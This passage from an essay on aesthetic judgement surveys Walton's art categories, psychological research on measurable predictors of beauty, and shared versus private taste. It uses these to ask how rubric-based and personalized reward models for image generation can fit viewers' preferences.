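Walton's example is *Guernica*, Picasso's painting about the bombing of a Basque town. Futility Closet's *Modes of Expression* (2020) reprints the passage in which Walton imagines a society that has no painting but makes works called guernicas. All guernicas have the colours and shapes of Picasso's picture, but their surfaces stand out from the wall like relief maps. Some roll gently and others are jagged. People in this society would count Picasso's picture as a perfectly flat guernica.

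They would see the same marks we do, but would probably not find them violent or dynamic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Walton's suggestion that the picture would strike them as "cold, stark, lifeless", or perhaps as restful or dull.

Walton explains the difference by sorting features relative to a category. Cavedon-Taylor quotes his thesis that the qualities a work seems to have depend on which of its features are standard, variable or contra-standard:

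- A standard feature is normal for works in the category, as flatness is for paintings.
- A variable feature differs from one work in the category to another, as the depicted figures do in paintings.
- A contra-standard feature tends to exclude a work from the category, as a chair leg sticking out of the canvas would for a painting.

Viewers who know paintings take the flatness of *Guernica* for granted and notice its broken figures. In the imagined society, every work has those figures, so viewers there would notice the flatness instead.

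Walton concludes that one way of seeing the picture is more correct than the other. Picasso intended to make a painting, and his society already had an established category of paintings, so the picture really is violent and dynamic. Some philosophers deny that a work's origin affects its aesthetic qualities in this way. In a later essay, *Aesthetic Properties*, Walton still treats those qualities as both perceptual and dependent on context.

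A rubric line such as "the use of colour is restrained" therefore has no settled meaning until the judge model is given the work's category. Three flat colours are normal in a screen-printed poster and don't make it look restrained, but they might make an oil painting look severe.

A prompt often supplies the category, but a prompt such as "a pony in a field" leaves open whether the image should be a photograph, a cartoon or a watercolour. Philosophers have discussed a similar problem in judging animals. A large Shetland pony may look lumbering to someone who sees it as a Shetland pony and charming to someone who sees it as a horse, and both categories are correct. The maker's intention can help to decide the category of a work of art, but a pony has no maker. Savcic argues that images from AICAN, a picture-generating system, lack the facts about their origin needed to categorize them correctly,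 so people can't evaluate them in the same way as human artworks. This objection seems weaker when the prompt specified a woodcut, because someone intended the image to be one.

### Dependence without a short rule

Walton's argument still allows the qualities of a picture to depend entirely on other facts, as long as those facts include its category. The entry on aesthetic judgment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the general idea. If two things differ aesthetically, they must also differ in some non-aesthetic way, and a thing can't change aesthetically while everything else about it stays the same. The entry accepts this dependence and also denies that there are useful laws of taste. Adding Hume's point about the age and temperament of readers gives:

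$$q = f(x, k, v)$$

Here *x* stands for all the plain features of an image, *k* for its category, *v* for its viewers, and *q* for an aesthetic quality or overall merit. Calling *f* a function means that the same *x*, *k* and *v* always give the same *q*. So if aesthetic qualities depend only on these inputs, such a function exists, even if no one can write it down.

Knowing that the function exists does not help much, because it might be an enormous list without any pattern. Even a grid of ten by ten black or white squares allows 2<sup>100</sup> pictures, or about 1.27 × 10<sup>30</sup>, too many for anyone to collect verdicts on. A model can learn the function from examples only if new images have similar qualities to the examples they resemble in the relevant respects.

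Handwriting shows that a pattern can be learnable even when no short rule captures it. Whether a mark is a 7 depends on its shape and on the writing system. A brief rule about strokes and angles that worked for everyone's handwriting would be very hard to write, yet neural networks trained on labelled examples read digits with very few errors. Aesthetic quality may have less of a pattern, or one that varies more between viewers. The scalar reward models that Su and colleagues tested did better than chance but were far less accurate than the digit networks.

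If a model did learn such a function well, particularists would still be right that there is no short rule for merit and no fixed weight for each quality. The model's success would depend on the taste of the people who supplied the examples. But particularists would have to give up any claim that plain features can't support predictions about works nobody has yet judged. Generalists would be right that taste is regular, though they would not have the brief list of principles that Beardsley wanted.

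If a neural network learned to judge artistic merit, taste would, strictly speaking, be codifiable, because a person with no taste could in theory do the network's calculations by hand and reach the same verdicts. But developers turned to rubrics because they wanted standards they could read and revise, and a network's billions of parameters don't provide such standards.

A rubric with lines such as "the lettering is graceful" combines a written rule with a learned function. The judge model detects grace in the pixels using what it has learned from how people use the word. The rubric then counts grace as a merit, and Sibley's later view supports at least a presumption that it is one.

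The learned step has a weakness that Hume noticed in ordinary criticism. Everyone praises elegance and spirit in writing, but when critics discuss particular works, they turn out to mean different things by those words. A judge model has learned "graceful" from people who use the word differently, and the rubric doesn't show whose usage the model follows. The developer can investigate by giving the model posters that designers have already sorted into graceful and clumsy, and comparing its answers with theirs.

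A rubric has to handle cases where a feature that is usually a merit becomes a flaw. If the judge model only reports whether a poster is witty, and a formula adds a point for wit, a joke on a poster for a memorial service earns the point. The developer can revise the criterion so that the judge model checks whether the wit suits the poster. That should prevent the mistake, but the judge model then needs taste that the rubric doesn't describe. Once the developer has revised every criterion this way, the judge model is deciding little more than whether the poster is good, which a scalar reward model already estimates.

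## Which measurable features predict what people find beautiful?

A rubric would be easier to apply if its criteria were features that a ruler or a short program could measure, such as proportion, contrast or colourfulness. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have looked for measurable features that predict what people find beautiful. At first they hoped for a single formula, but more recently they have combined many weak predictors.

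### Fechner's rectangles

The golden ratio divides a line so that the ratio of the shorter part to the longer equals the ratio of the longer part to the whole, about 0.618. Adolf Zeising, a German psychologist, declared it a universal law of beauty in nature and art. Gustav Fechner tested the idea by showing people ten rectangles, ranging from a square to one 2.5 times as long as it was wide, and asking them to choose the best and the worst. *The golden ratio* (2024) recounts that people chose the rectangle with a ratio of 0.62 as best more often than any other. In the figures Fechner published in 1876, it got 35 percent of the choices, the two rectangles closest to it in shape got about 20 percent each, and the square got 3 percent.

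However, the golden rectangle was well inside the range of rectangles shown, and people without a strong preference may have chosen it because they avoided the extremes. Godkewitsch (1974) changed the range and found that people's favourite changed too.

The results also depend on how researchers summarize people's choices. If half of a group prefers a ratio of 0.5 and the other half prefers 0.74, the average is 0.62, although nobody chose it. *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness* (2021) suggests this as one reason why replications disagree. Its experiments found a slight preference for the golden ratio in photographs of people and, in one of two experiments, in sculptures and paintings. They found no such preference in geometric figures, where Fechner had found one.

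Even a clear preference for a golden figure may have a cause other than the golden ratio. In *Golden spiral or Fibonacci spiral* (2024), 79.2 percent of participants preferred a golden spiral to the Fibonacci spiral, which approximates it. But 81.1 percent also preferred an Archimedean spiral to Dürer's approximation of it, and the Archimedean spiral is unrelated to the golden ratio. Both approximations are made of joined circular arcs, so their curvature changes abruptly at each join, and people may dislike the joins.

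### Order divided by complexity

The Harvard mathematician George Birkhoff wanted a formula that covered far more than rectangles. According to Douchova (2015), he became interested in the question while listening to music, when he noticed how much the pattern of the tones mattered. His book *Aesthetic Measure* (1933) proposes

$$M = \frac{O}{C}$$

where *M* is the aesthetic measure, *O* is order and *C* is complexity. He worked out separate scoring schemes for polygons, vases, music and poetry. Futility Closet's *Graceful Figures* (2011) gives some of the results: a Ming jar came first among eight vases with 0.80, and the opening of Coleridge's "Kubla Khan" scored 0.83.

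For a polygon, *C* is the number of different straight lines on which the sides lie, and a square has four. Order is the sum *V* + *E* + *R* + *HV* − *F*:

| Term | What earns or loses points | Square |
|---|---|---|
| *V* | Mirror symmetry about a vertical axis | 1 |
| *E* | Balance, so that the figure looks as if it would stand up | 1 |
| *R* | Rotational symmetry: half the number of positions in one full turn that look the same, up to a limit of 3 | 2 |
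| *HV* | Sides that follow a grid of horizontal and vertical lines | 2 |
| *F* | A deduction for unsatisfactory form, such as very sharp angles | 0 |

The square therefore gets *M* = (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 − 0) / 4 = 1.5, the highest score of any polygon. An oblong rectangle looks the same in only two positions, so its *R* is 1 and its *M* is 5/4, or 1.25. The golden rectangle and rectangles of similar proportions all get this score, because proportion hardly affects *M*. Birkhoff ranks the square above every other rectangle, but almost none of Fechner's participants chose it.

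Birkhoff set the points by his own judgement rather than fitting them to people's ratings. When R. C. Davis (1936) compared people's rankings of polygons with Birkhoff's order, he found little agreement. Hans Eysenck, who also collected ratings of the polygons, concluded that people enjoy complexity as well as order, so a formula should multiply the two. Under such a formula, an elaborate star with many symmetries can score higher than a square.

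Later work supports the part of Birkhoff's formula that rewards symmetry. In *Aesthetic Preference for Polygon Shape*, Friedenberg and Bertamini (2015) had people rate eight-sided figures of roughly equal area. People rated partly symmetrical figures higher, as Birkhoff would expect. They also gave higher ratings to figures with a longer outline, which his formula can't explain because complexity (*C*) is normally eight for all of them.

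### Berlyne's curve

In *Aesthetics and Psychobiology* (1971), Daniel Berlyne argued that novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity all raise a viewer's arousal. In his account, low arousal activates a reward system in the brain, and higher arousal also activates an aversion system that eventually outweighs the reward. Pleasure is the difference between the two, so as arousal increases, pleasure rises, peaks and then falls in an upside-down U. The theory predicts that people will find a blank wall dull and a page of random dots unpleasant, and will like something in between.

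Some results fit the arousal explanation. *The Perceived Beauty of Regular Polygon Tessellations* (2019) reports ratings of the eleven ways to tile a surface with regular polygons so that every corner looks alike. Liking peaked for tilings with two types of polygon (the possible range is one to three) and for tilings with five polygons around each corner (the range is three to six). But participants also liked triangles best, and every tiling with five polygons around a corner has at least three triangles there. The peak may therefore reflect a liking for triangles rather than arousal.

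Martindale, Moore and Borkum (1990) reported experiments that contradicted Berlyne. Liking often rose steadily with the features he had named, or dipped at middle levels, and how meaningful people found a picture predicted their liking better than its complexity did. An average curve can also mislead. Güçlütürk and colleagues (2016) found that a group's average liking formed an upside-down U largely because the group mixed people who preferred simple images with people who preferred complex ones.

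The theory is also too easy to defend against contrary results. If liking rises with complexity, a defender can say that the pictures were all below the peak in complexity, and if liking falls, that they were all above it. To test the curve, an experimenter has to establish in advance where the peak should be, without using the liking ratings.

### The pleasure of easy seeing

Rolf Reber, Norbert Schwarz and Piotr Winkielman (2004) proposed that people like what they can perceive easily, because easy perception feels slightly pleasant and viewers attribute that pleasure to the object. This would explain preferences for symmetry, high contrast and familiar pictures. Half of a symmetrical figure repeats the other half, high contrast makes a shape easier to pick out, and a familiar picture takes less work to perceive than a new one.

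The same three psychologists had earlier run an experiment that changed how easy a picture was to see without changing the picture itself. They flashed an outline too briefly for people to notice, then showed a drawing. People liked the drawing more if the outline had matched it.

Ease of processing can't fully explain beauty, however. Redies (2015), in *Combining universal beauty and cultural context in a unifying model*, points out that the three lights of a traffic signal are an excellent stimulus for the visual system but not especially beautiful, and that printers have optimized ordinary text for reading without making it beautiful. Art that is hard to take in is a bigger problem for the theory. A cubist portrait is harder to make out than a passport photograph, but its admirers don't like it less for that. The theory's proponents can reply that experts find such work easier than beginners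 do, and that ease is most pleasing when it is unexpected. This helps explain the appeal of a picture that suddenly makes sense after some effort, but not why people go on admiring one that stays puzzling.

Recent studies use neural networks to estimate the effort of seeing. *Less is more* (2025) counts the units a picture activates in an image-recognition network, as a stand-in for the energy the brain would use to process it. It finds that people like pictures less when the count is higher.

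Ekinci, Buhlmann and Kaiser (2026), in *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content*, tested a related idea on two films shown without sound. One group of 37 people watched the nature documentary *Home*, and another group of 30 watched *Loving Vincent*, an animated film in the style of van Gogh's paintings. Both groups used a slider to rate the film's visual appeal continuously as they watched. To measure fluency, the researchers divided each frame into two halves, using alternate squares of an eight-by-eight chessboard pattern, and fed each half into a network separately. They then measured how similar the network's responses to the two halves were, how the halves combined into the response to the whole frame, and how strong the response was overall.

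In *Home*, frames appealed more when their parts were alike and combined well, and when the network responded less strongly. In *Loving Vincent*, all three relationships reversed. Ekinci and colleagues suggest that viewers may treat a painted film as art and enjoy the effort it requires. Another explanation they mention is that the network was trained on photographs and may measure fluency badly in paintings. Two films are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who took these measures from nature footage and rewarded them in painterly images would make those images less appealing.

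### Adding up many features

If no single feature settles the matter, several weak ones together might do better. Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Aesthetic preference for art emerges from a weighted integration*, a preprint of work they published in 2021, used 1,001 paintings. Seven people rated all of them in a laboratory on a four-point scale, and 1,359 people online rated about 60 each. The model is a weighted sum:

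$$\text{predicted liking} = w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{13} f_{13}$$

Each *f* is a feature of the painting and each *w* is a weight the researchers fitted to the ratings. Software measured nine low-level features, including hue contrast, blur and the size of the largest region. Thirteen people with art experience supplied the other four by rating how abstract, dynamic and warm each painting looked, and whether its emotional tone was positive or negative.

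The researchers measured accuracy as the correlation between predicted and actual ratings of paintings or people left out of the fitting, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Accuracy was above chance for all seven laboratory participants (*p* < 0.001 for each). The researchers had also used those participants' ratings to choose the thirteen features, so the online group is a more independent test, and accuracy was above chance there too. The model did somewhat worse with the low-level features alone but was still well above chance. The low-level features also predicted ratings of 716 photographs by 382 new people, and weights fitted to photographs predicted ratings of paintings. In *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, a commentary on the published version, Zhang and Kreiman describe the result as a partial explanation of preference, which seems accurate.

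Isenberg held that no plain description of a work gives anyone grounds to expect to like it more. Even partial success at predicting what people find beautiful from plainly describable features, such as hue contrast and blur, counts against him. It doesn't refute the particularists' point that a quality can help one work and harm another, because fitted weights capture only each feature's average effect.

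### Features from deep networks

A network trained to recognize objects converts an image into thousands of numbers, layer by layer, and researchers can use these numbers as features instead of choosing features by hand. *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value* (Iigaya, Yi and colleagues, 2023) reports that such a network, adapted to predict liking, did about as well as the paper's weighted sum at predicting the ratings of six people who each rated 1,000 paintings.

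Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used 180 neural networks, none trained on beauty ratings, to predict how beautiful people find images. For each network, they fitted a regression from its activations to the average ratings of all the images but one, predicted the rating of the remaining image, and repeated this for every image. For networks trained on object recognition, the predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.746 on a set of 900 images and 0.671 on a set of 562.

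Average ratings contain some noise, so no predictor can be perfect, and the researchers allowed for this. In the smaller set, the averages from one half of the raters matched those from the other half with an estimated reliability of 0.862. The share of explainable variance that a model accounts for is the squared correlation divided by the squared reliability:

$$\frac{0.671^2}{0.862^2} \approx 0.61$$

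A typical network accounted for about 61 percent of what any model could have explained. Across ratings of beauty, emotional tone and arousal, the best network trained on images alone reached 73 percent, while the best one trained on images and their captions reached 87 percent, though it was also trained on far more images.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of image. In the smaller set, the correlation was 0.884 for faces but only 0.451 for art, partly because people agree less about art, which makes the average rating less reliable. Weights fitted to landscapes in one set predicted the ratings of landscapes in the other, with correlations of 0.45 to 0.47. Weights fitted to faces barely predicted ratings of the other set's images, with an average correlation of 0.055.

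A rubric consists of words, so it matters how well verbal descriptions can predict beauty ratings. *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (Conwell, Hamblin, et al., 2024) used a model to caption the 900 images, then predicted the ratings from the captions alone. The first captions accounted for 39 percent of the explainable variance, compared with about 85 percent for the image features behind them. Other captions and a better language model raised the figure to 60 percent. A brief account of what is in a picture therefore leaves out much of the information that predicts its rating. These results are weak evidence about the limits of language, since the captions were short and were not written to describe beauty. A caption can also predict a rating well just by mentioning a beach.

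### Holding the subject still

People may rate a photograph highly because they like beaches, whatever its contrast or colour. To reduce this effect, Parraga, Penacchio and colleagues (2025), in *Aesthetics without Semantics*, collected 5,684 photographs of natural scenes, excluding people, animals, man-made objects and obvious postcard views. They also wanted ugly pictures, which are rare in online collections because few people upload them. Forty students edited 919 images to look as beautiful as possible and 872 to look as ugly as possible. The researchers then applied the uglifying edits at random to 2,951 more. Each of the 10,426 images received 100 ratings.

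The correlations below compare this collection with AVA, a widely used set of about 250,000 photographs from an online contest site.

| Feature | Unedited nature photographs | All nature images, edited ones included | AVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast at several scales | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.00 |
| Global contrast factor | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Perceived colourfulness | 0.36 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Average distance of colours from white | 0.20 | −0.22 | −0.02 |
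| Sharpness of focus | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.06 |
| Left–right symmetry | −0.27 | −0.34 | −0.03 |

Simple features predicted ratings better when the images varied less in subject than those in AVA. Contrast at several scales accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the ratings of nature images (0.51 squared is 0.26) and none in AVA. Parraga and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of subjects in AVA, which seems plausible. But AVA's ratings also cluster near the middle of the scale, and contest voters may reward clever responses to the weekly theme, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject.

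The symmetry result shows that a criterion with a sensible name can reward something else. People usually like symmetry in faces and abstract patterns, but in these nature photographs, higher symmetry scores went with lower ratings. The program that measured symmetry used a network trained to recognize objects, and its developers had checked its scores against people's ratings of album covers. In the nature photographs, it gave high scores to murky, low-contrast scenes whose left and right sides looked much alike.

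### What happens when a feature increases

All these correlations compare different images. Training needs to know something else, namely whether people would like an image more if it had more of the feature:

$$\Delta = L(x_{+}) - L(x)$$

Here *L* is average liking, *x* is an image, and *x*<sub>+</sub> is the same image with only the feature increased. A feature can correlate strongly with liking while Δ is zero or negative.

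Among the unedited nature photographs, more colourful pictures got higher ratings. But when the students tried to make pictures ugly, they drained the colour from some and exaggerated it in others until the trees and rocks looked unnatural. When those images are included, the correlation between ratings and perceived colourfulness disappears, and the one for distance from white changes sign. Photographers rarely publish pictures with extremely strong colours, so the unedited collection contained little evidence of what too much colour does. A model trained to increase colourfulness would soon leave the range in which the positive correlation held.

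A missing correlation can also mislead, because the feature may still affect how beautiful people find a picture. Sharpness of focus had almost no relation to liking, yet students both blurred and over-sharpened pictures to make them uglier. Most published photographs are already in reasonable focus, so sharpness varies too little among them to show much correlation. The global contrast factor, a measure meant to match how people perceive contrast, also had no correlation with liking among unedited photographs. But it averaged 8.4 in the images students had uglified, 10.0 in the unedited ones and 13.1 in those they had beautified. This suggests that raising contrast helps, though the students could move several sliders at once, so other changes may explain the difference in beauty.

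A feature may also correlate with liking only because it often appears in things people like. Ekinci and colleagues found that blue and green frames appealed more than red and yellow ones, and they suggest that people associate those colours with sky, water and forests. If so, tinting a portrait blue adds the colour but not the scenery people associate with it. *Item Features Interact With Item Category in Their Influence on Preferences* reports that people preferred faces with more saturated colour but had no such preference for snacks or abstract fractal images. *Effects of hue and orientation on naturalness and preference* (2026) reports that people's ratings of paintings often fall when experimenters shift the colours or turn the picture upside down. Painters usually choose colours to suit the particular picture, so shifting them in either direction can make it worse.

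To measure directly how colourfulness affects liking, a developer could take images from the model she intends to train, make five versions of each with different levels of colourfulness, and ask people to choose between versions of the same image. This would show how colourful people like portraits, landscapes and posters to be, and a criterion could then reward a range of colourfulness instead of a maximum. This method is slower than computing correlations, and it is even harder to apply to deep-network features, because nobody can increase one of a network's thousands of numbers while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

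## How much of taste is shared, and can a reward fit one person?

Most of the ratings that researchers tried to predict from measurable features were averages over many people. Averages can be very stable even when individuals disagree. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings from one half of the raters correlated at 0.976 with those from the other half, but the average correlation between two individual raters was about 0.40. The first figure is so high mainly because the study had many raters.

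### Separating taste from noise

When two people rate a painting differently, they may have different tastes, or one of them may not have been paying attention. You can't tell which from one rating each, so Hönekopp, a psychologist who studied facial attractiveness, had people rate the same faces twice. A person's departure from the majority is private taste if it appears both times and noise if it disappears.

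Suppose a painting's average rating is 4 out of 7, and one viewer usually rates paintings one point above average. We would expect her to give this one a 5. If she rates it twice and gives it a 7 both times, she likes it 2 points more than expected. If she gives it a 7 and then a 5, our best estimate is that she likes it 1 point more than expected, and we treat the difference between her two ratings as noise.

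Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, applied this method to 95 women, most of them psychology students in Vienna. The women rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces on a seven-point scale, and did so again a week later. About half of them followed their own taste, and their ratings varied for these reasons:

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
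|---|---|---|
| Image: some images get higher ratings from everyone (shared taste) | 0.460 | 1.179 |
| Person × image: a person consistently likes particular images more or less than expected (private taste) | 1.342 | 0.677 |
| Person: some people give higher ratings to everything | 0.380 | 0.260 |
| Noise | 0.653 | 0.480 |

Hönekopp proposed two indices for the private share of taste. They differ in how they treat people who give high ratings to everything:

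$$b_1 = \frac{\text{person × image}}{\text{person × image} + \text{image}} \qquad b_2 = \frac{\text{person × image} + \text{person}}{\text{person × image} + \text{image} + \text{person}}$$

For abstract art, *b*<sub>1</sub> is 0.74 and *b*<sub>2</sub> is 0.79, compared with 0.36 and 0.44 for faces. Leder and colleagues summarize the private share as 75 percent for art and 40 percent for faces, round figures that match neither index exactly. For a reward, *b*<sub>1</sub> is better, because a person who adds a point to every rating still prefers the same image in each pair. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* also leaves the person component out of private taste, since that component may only reflect how people use the scale.

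The remaining women rated the images as they thought other people would. Their average guesses correlated with the first group's average ratings at 0.98 for faces, but at only 0.64 for abstract art. A developer who writes a rubric for the public has to make the same kind of guess, and would probably do worse with abstract art than with portraits.

The shares also depend on which images people rate. If all the images are about equally appealing, people have little to agree on, and the share of private taste looks larger. Leder and colleagues chose images that varied in appeal, so their figure for art isn't due to a uniform set. But their participants were young women without expertise in art, and other groups may differ.

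### What people agree about

*Beautiful secrets* (Tractinsky and Klimov, 2022), a paper on using people's taste in images in place of passwords, summarizes an experiment by Vessel and Rubin. The average correlation between two people's ratings was 0.46 for images of the real world and 0.20 for abstract images. People were about equally consistent with themselves on both, with correlations of 0.71 and 0.67, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. When a second experiment made it hard for people to use the meaning of the images, agreement fell to about the same low level for both kinds. This suggests that people agree about a photograph of a beach largely because a beach means similar things to them.

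Vessel and other colleagues later compared ratings of photographs of natural landscapes and buildings in *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts*. People agreed more about the landscapes, although each person's own ratings were equally consistent for both. According to Tractinsky and Klimov, shared taste accounted for about a third of the variance in ratings of landscapes and a fifth for buildings. Vessel's explanation is that faces and landscapes matter to everyone's behaviour in similar ways, while buildings and artworks don't.

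*Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment* lists correlations between one person's ratings and the average of everyone else's: 0.85 for faces, 0.60 for landscapes, about 0.39 for architecture and 0.31 for artworks. Since even the correlation for artworks is positive, knowing that others love an artwork is a modest reason to expect that the next person will like it. The Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics (2018) overstated the disagreement when it announced these results with the remark that one person's favourite artwork was likely to be another's least favourite.

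Twins can show whether private taste comes from a person's genes or upbringing. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024), in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, reanalysed ratings of abstract images, scenes and faces by 1,547 Australian twins. People again agreed least about abstract images, but they agreed more about scenes than about faces, so faces don't always come first. Averaged over the three kinds of image, two people's ratings correlated as follows:

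| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Identical twins | 0.64 |
| Fraternal twins | 0.60 |
| Unrelated people of the same sex and similar age | 0.54 |

Genes have a small effect on which images people prefer, and a larger one on how high their ratings are overall and how closely those ratings follow the majority's. Genetic differences accounted for 26 to 41 percent of the variation in these two tendencies. For abstract images, however, Bignardi and colleagues found no genetic influence on how closely people followed the majority, and attributed 29 percent of the variation to the environment that twins share. Identical twins have the same genes and usually the same childhood home, yet they agree only slightly more than strangers do. A developer is therefore unlikely to learn much about a user's private taste from facts about her background.

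### The most that one score can achieve

Private taste limits how well any common score can fit one person, however good its criteria are. A simple model shows roughly where the limit lies. Let *t* be how much a particular viewer likes an image, leaving out noise:

$$t = m + d$$

Here *m* is the average liking of everyone, and *d* is this viewer's own consistent departure from it. We can choose the scale so that *t* has a variance of 1, of which *s* comes from *m* and 1 − *s* from *d*. A score that is the same for everyone can't include *d*, because *d* differs from person to person and averages out to zero. The best common score is therefore *m* itself. If *m* and *d* are uncorrelated, the covariance of *m* and *t* is *s*, and their correlation is

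$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s}\cdot\sqrt{1}} = \sqrt{s}$$

Reward training mostly needs the order of two images. The common score gets the order right when the difference in *m* has the same sign as the difference in *t*. These differences also correlate at √*s*. If they follow a normal distribution, they have the same sign with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}$$

| Shared part of stable taste, *s* | Correlation with one person's taste | Pairs in the right order |
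|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 78% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 90% |

The rows for 0.25 and 0.60 use Leder and colleagues' round figures for abstract art and faces. Using *b*<sub>1</sub> gives 67 and 79 percent, so the rounding hardly matters. Vessel and Rubin's experiment leads to similar numbers. Dividing the agreement between people by each person's agreement with themselves roughly removes the noise. This makes *s* about 0.65 for real-world images and 0.30 for abstract ones, which puts the ceilings at about 80 and 68 percent.

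In practice, developers test a score against noisy ratings, which lowers its measured accuracy further. With the noise that Leder and colleagues found, a score that captured shared taste perfectly would match the order of one person's single ratings in about 64 percent of pairs of abstract artworks and 75 percent of pairs of faces.

These figures are illustrations because the model assumes that likings are normally distributed, that private taste is equally strong in everyone, and that pairs are drawn at random from the whole set of images. Reward training instead compares images made for the same prompt. Compared with a varied set, *s* will be lower if those images are all about equally good and higher if one has an obvious flaw, such as a hand with seven fingers. Disagreement between people probably explains part of the modest accuracy that Su and colleagues measured for scalar reward models,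 but the calculation can't determine how much, because the votes they used also reflect prompt faithfulness.

### Do people weigh the same criteria differently?

A reward can pass the ceiling only if it takes account of who is looking. That would be easy if private taste were just a matter of emphasis, because one rubric could then serve everyone with different weights. Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested this idea against two others on ten public datasets with about 20,000 raters. For a poster, the possibilities would be:

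- **Emphasis.** Everyone likes a recognizable subject and strong colour, but some people care more about the subject and others about the colour.
- **Reversal.** Most people like a recognizable subject, but some prefer posters without one.
- **Quirks.** A person likes a particular poster for reasons that its subject, colour and other common features don't capture, perhaps because it reminds her of a holiday.

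Higashi's model places each image on eight dimensions that are the same for everyone. A neural network summarizes each person in four numbers, estimated from some of their judgments, and the model uses these numbers to adjust the dimensions. Higashi trained one version that allowed no individual differences, one that allowed differences of emphasis, one that also allowed reversals, and one that also allowed quirks. Higashi then tested how well each version predicted the judgments of people left out of the training. If allowing reversals doesn't improve the predictions, for example, differences of emphasis may be enough.

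For faces, it was mostly enough to let people differ in emphasis. In one dataset, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces, and a person's ratings correlated at 0.590 with the average of other people's. Using 20 of the person's own ratings to help predict the rest raised the correlation to 0.622, and allowing reversals added nothing. Predictions can miss some reversals, so Higashi also estimated people's weights directly from their ratings. In a dataset of 60 people who each rated 5,500 faces, nobody's weights were opposed to the majority's overall.

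Artworks were different. Higashi used ratings by 553 people of paintings and other works in 26 styles. With 100 ratings from each person, the correlations between predicted and actual ratings were:

| Version of the model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| No individual differences | 0.432 |
| Emphasis | 0.554 |
| Emphasis and reversals | 0.575 |

People differed most in whether they preferred abstract or figurative art, which accounted for 64 percent of the variation in their weights. On that dimension, 28 percent of raters leaned the opposite way from the population as a whole. Most people had fairly weak preferences, and the number of people fell gradually as preferences got stronger in either direction, so the 28 percent weren't a separate group. Only 9.6 percent had weights that opposed the majority's overall.

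In one dataset of photographs, 29 percent of raters preferred still lifes and close-ups to the landscapes and architecture that most people liked. Another photograph dataset showed little sign of such opposite preferences. People agreed even less about jokes than about art, yet allowing for opposite preferences barely improved the predictions for jokes, so low agreement doesn't prove that people want opposite things.

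The 28 percent figure doesn't necessarily apply to people in general. The 129 university students in Japan and China who rated 2,345 of the same artworks differed much less from one another. Allowing for differences in emphasis improved the correlation by 0.028, compared with 0.123 in the larger group, and only 3.1 percent of the students had weights that opposed the majority's overall. Higashi checked that the smaller number of raters didn't cause this, but couldn't tell whether culture, age, recruitment or the rating scale did. Students who went against the majority in art were also no more likely to do so for fashion or landscapes.

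The study was exploratory, and Higashi formulated the possibilities after analysing the first dataset. Higashi also trained the version with quirks only on faces, so it is unclear how much of people's taste in art lies outside any common set of features. And the model's eight dimensions aren't rubric criteria such as "the composition is balanced". But if the result for art holds up, a common rubric that rewards a recognizable subject will be wrong for some viewers, however many points it awards. A personal rubric would have to be able to subtract points for a recognizable subject.

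Bethi, Jhade and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, were much less successful at predicting individuals. Five people rated 477 paintings. For each person, they trained a network on about 140 paintings and tested it on 99 others of the same type, abstract or representational. Its predictions correlated with the person's own ratings at 0.26 to 0.40, compared with 0.56 to 0.67 for a network that predicted the average of all five. For the beauty of representational paintings, a network trained on the other four people's average predicted a person better than one trained on the person's own ratings (0.39 versus 0.34). Bethi and colleagues conclude that predicting individuals isn't feasible with so little data and may take orders of magnitude more.

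Higashi's results suggest that the method was a bigger obstacle than the amount of data. Bethi and colleagues had to fit more than a million weights in the first layer of their network to about 140 noisy ratings. Higashi's model had already learned from hundreds of other people how tastes in art vary, so it only had to estimate where a new person fits in. Individual ratings are also harder to predict than averages partly because single ratings are noisy, and more training data would not make that noise predictable.

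### Rewards for one person

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, built a personalized reward called PAMELA. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from two recent image models, with about 15 people rating each image. Their network predicts a rating from the image, its prompt, a description of the rater and a set of numbers learned for that rater. A new user first rates 15 images. The system then finds the five known raters whose tastes seem closest and blends their numbers.

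For new users, PAMELA ranked 66.3 percent of image pairs in the same order as the user's own ratings. HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user, reached 64.3 percent, and the older LAION aesthetic predictor reached 51.1 percent. The two-point gain over HPSv3 is small, and some of it may come from the fact that PAMELA, unlike HPSv3, was trained on the same kinds of images and raters used in the test. Many of the pairs were close to ties, and when Maerten and colleagues left those out, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80 percent.

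A harder test used only pairs on which users disagreed. A single score for all users can do no better than chance on these pairs, because whenever it is right about one user it is wrong about another. PAMELA got 55.2 percent of them right for new users and 61.4 percent for users whose ratings it had trained on. It therefore detects some individual taste, but very little after 15 ratings.

Maerten and colleagues also tested whether people like the results. They had a language model rewrite prompts repeatedly, keeping the versions whose images scored highest, and then asked six users from the training data to choose between images in 7,650 pairs. They converted the choices to Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

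| Image | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Optimized with PAMELA for the person judging | 1065 |
| Optimized with PAMELA for another user | 1038 |
| Not optimized | 1016 |
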